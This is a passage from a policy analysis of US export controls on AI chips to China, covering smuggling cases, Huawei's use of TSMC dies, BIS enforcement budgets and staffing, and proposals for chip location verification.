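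The researchers reproduced the starting numbers for different layouts and compared them with published weights. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that the match disappeared when they changed the number of cores. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026) reports that the method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 tested models whose developers had disclosed it. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

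This is good evidence that leading Chinese developers had access to chips that Washington had refused to sell them. But it can't be added to the smuggling estimates. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying they had not established where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone had broken the law. The traces identify only the chip that generated the starting numbers, and the researchers inferred that the same kind of chip was used for training.

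A senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips believed to be in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. In July 2026, US official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand. If both accusations were right, Chinese companies were smuggling some chips while renting others.

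### The main cases

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers they had allegedly diverted. CNAS puts the value at $390 million. Two entries in Epoch's list, Aperia and Li Ming, add up to the same amount and represent about 15,600 H100s. Prosecutors accused the men of deceiving suppliers about where the servers would go, so the case depended on Singapore's fraud law rather than the American ban.

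The US Justice Department's cases that year were much smaller. In August it charged two Chinese nationals with shipping AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China from their company in El Monte, California, through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Epoch attributes about 1,600 H100s to the company, ALX Solutions. In November the department charged four people over a scheme in which Janford Realtor, a Florida company, exported 400 A100s. In December it announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Epoch attributes 1,776 H100s to them.

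Together these three cases cover about 3,500 H100-equivalents, roughly 0.5% of Epoch's median estimate. The Hao Global announcement came on 8 December, the same day Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same processor as the H100.

In the far larger Supermicro case, the Justice Department indicted three people in 2026, including a company executive, over $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers sent to an intermediary in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the intermediary had nowhere to store or use so many servers, and most of them went on to China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly arrived in China in April and May 2025 alone, just as BIS was publishing its guidance on spotting diversion. Epoch notes that BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment became public. Some of the enforcement work done in 2025 therefore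 doesn't appear in that year's cases.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Scott Bessent complained about in November 2026, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, after its founding in 2023. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

unaccounted for. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, though the structure is hard to untangle. Nvidia maintains that the data centres are legitimate and that its staff have inspected them, according to UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*. The American and Singaporean governments were still investigating in November 2026.

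Huawei used deception to get chips made. US export controls bar TSMC from manufacturing advanced chips for Huawei, but in 2024 analysts found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's Ascend processors. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any connection with Huawei. TSMC alerted the US government in October 2024 and stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. TSMC also came under investigation, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that it might have to pay $1 billion or more.

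This case may matter as much as all the smuggled Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei's roughly one million Ascend 910Cs would together match about 600,000 H100s at running models, which is close to Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. The comparison applies only to inference, and Huawei did not get all the parts for the chips by deception. Inspections that looked only for missing Nvidia servers would not have detected any of this computing power.

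Other governments have also begun to stop shipments. Under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of advanced American chips in 2025. Its customs service seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October. Both shipments carried false descriptions. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials linked them to one syndicate.

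### Money and staff

GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. About $58 million of the $97 million increase came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent part of it on implementing and enforcing export controls. CNAS calculates, however, that the enforcement budget alone fell over time after adjusting for inflation, even though BIS took on sweeping controls against Russia and China in 2022.

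The total budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then stayed at $191 million in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) states that each enforcement officer had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, far more than at comparable agencies. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that BIS had 12 export control officers overseas. With so few to cover the whole world, it could not have regularly checked the data centres opening across Southeast Asia.

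The table includes fiscal 2027 because the request for that year shows how the administration judged the earlier budgets.

| Fiscal year | BIS total | Enforcement budget | Enforcement positions | Enforcement officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, granted | $191 million | $86 million | 247 | 12 (in mid-2025) |
| 2025, granted | $191 million | not separately set out in the 2026 request | not separately set out in the 2026 request | 12 (in mid-2025) |
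| 2026, requested | $303 million | $192 million | 473 | 30 |
| 2026, granted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

The later overseas figures, from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), could include staff other than export control officers, so they may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones. The totals for 2026 and 2027 come from Torres (2026), a trade lawyer.

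To compare the budget with the smuggling, take CNAS's median for 2024 and assume a price of $25,000 a chip, about what Epoch's figures imply for the Aperia servers:

140,000 × $25,000 = $3.5 billion

$3.5 billion ÷ $86 million ≈ 41.

Smugglers moved about $41 worth of AI chips into China for every dollar BIS spent on all enforcement. At CNAS's low estimate of 10,000 chips, the figure is about $3. Both figures assume a price of $25,000 per chip. Some of the chips were cheaper A100s, but dealers in China also charged far more than $25,000. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s came to $120 million, or $50,000 each.

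The legal trade was larger still, with Nvidia's data-centre business taking in about $115 billion in its financial year to January 2025. BIS spent less than 8 cents on enforcement for every $100 of those sales. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the imbalance, because the FBI and Homeland Security also investigate smuggling and BIS's budget doesn't cover their agents.

CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double the $55 million it gives for BIS's enforcement budget. The $55 million appears to include only the part of the budget that BIS classes as defence-related. The profits still exceed the full budget of $86 million, but by less.

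### Checking where a chip is

An inspector can visit only a few data centres, but a chip could report on itself. CNAS proposes software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

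10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres

away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there. A smuggler can slow the reply down but can't make it arrive sooner. He would have to steal the secret key inside the chip and answer from somewhere else.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill would give the Commerce Department six months after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. It would also require sellers to report any diversion they learned of.

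Nvidia objected to compulsory controls built into its hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a back door or kill switch would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because Beijing was suspicious about tracking in the H20. Reber's argument is strongest against a switch that disables a chip. A check that only confirms a chip's location doesn't need such a switch, although any added software can have flaws. Reber distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that the user manages, and in December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software of this kind. Smugglers would not install it, although honest customers might well do so.

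Even a compulsory location check would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be where their owner said they were. Cloud companies can verify who their customers are, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a customer turned away by one provider can divide its work among several others.

### What the small budgets say about motive

An enforcement unit of 247 people is hard to reconcile with a government-wide belief that a lead in compute would soon be decisive. Officials accepted much bigger losses elsewhere. The April 2025 ban on the H20 was expected to cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter, while the administration requested only $112 million more for BIS in fiscal 2026. Enforcement was one of the cheapest ways to protect the lead. CNAS thought it would probably pay for itself, because several of the smuggling cases from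 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

Part of the explanation is that Congress sets the budget. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reports that the House committee supported the full $303 million for 2026. The Senate committee proposed $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final $235 million gave the administration less than 40% of the increase it wanted. The low figure for 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what the White House believed.

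But the White House could have done more without Congress. CNAS points out that BIS could already have required companies to report each export or resale of a controlled chip, and made proof of location a condition of export licences. The intelligence agencies could have made smuggling a top priority. Biden's officials did propose regular reports on chips, as part of the diffusion framework, but only in their last week in office. If the White House had felt real urgency, it would probably have tried such measures sooner.

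Agencies take time to hire and train investigators, but Buchanan's account suggests that the White House could expand AI staffing within two years when it made this a priority. He told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to work on AI across many agencies, about four times the size of BIS's enforcement unit. The comparison is not exact, because he had more influence over those domestic agencies than over export enforcement, and different budgets funded the new staff.

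The best defence of the Biden administration is that smuggling became visible late. In October 2023, CNAS's specialists still expected the number of chips smuggled that year to be in the hundreds or low thousands. Newspapers reported large cases in the summer of 2024, too late to affect the 2024 budget and late for the 2025 one. Officials had some warning, because CNAS had predicted that the trade would grow and Chinese military buyers had been using shell companies since at least 2015, but a small budget is still easier to excuse in 2023 than in 2025.

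Buchanan thought the best argument against the controls was that BIS was "chronically underfunded" and the American government could not enforce them. He didn't dispute the shortage of money, and said he would have "bulked up" enforcement if he had had a freer hand. But he said the government could and should enforce the controls. The smuggling estimates give his view some support. Even 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a small part of the world's compute, and the buyers paid well above the normal price. Even with widespread smuggling, the controls can leave China with far fewer chips than it would otherwise have bought.

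Buchanan wanted more enforcement and did not get it, which matters for the question of motive. His account fits a government in which a few people felt urgency about compute while the budget for protecting it was set routinely. The flat funding of fiscal 2024 and 2025 is what one would expect under the technology-denial view. It is only moderate evidence against the closing-window view, because it resulted from decisions by both Congress and the White House.

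Enforcement became tougher under Trump. According to Kessler, BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". But the additional money arrived only after Trump signed the 2026 budget on 23 January (McPherson 2026). The company settlements Kessler listed concerned chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics, not smuggled AI chips. Such cases often take years, so some of the work probably began under Biden.

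Licensing loosened over the same period, which need not conflict with prosecuting smugglers. An official who wants to trade chip sales for revenue or concessions also has a reason to stop smuggling, because a smuggled chip earns the government nothing and makes a licence less valuable. A policy of denying China the technology would also explain the prosecutions, but not the approvals. Kessler complained that Biden's officials had "rubber-stamped" licences, but by May 2026 his own agency had approved 879,000 chips for China, though few had arrived by the autumn. On Epoch's median estimate, the approved chips had more computing power than all those that smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.
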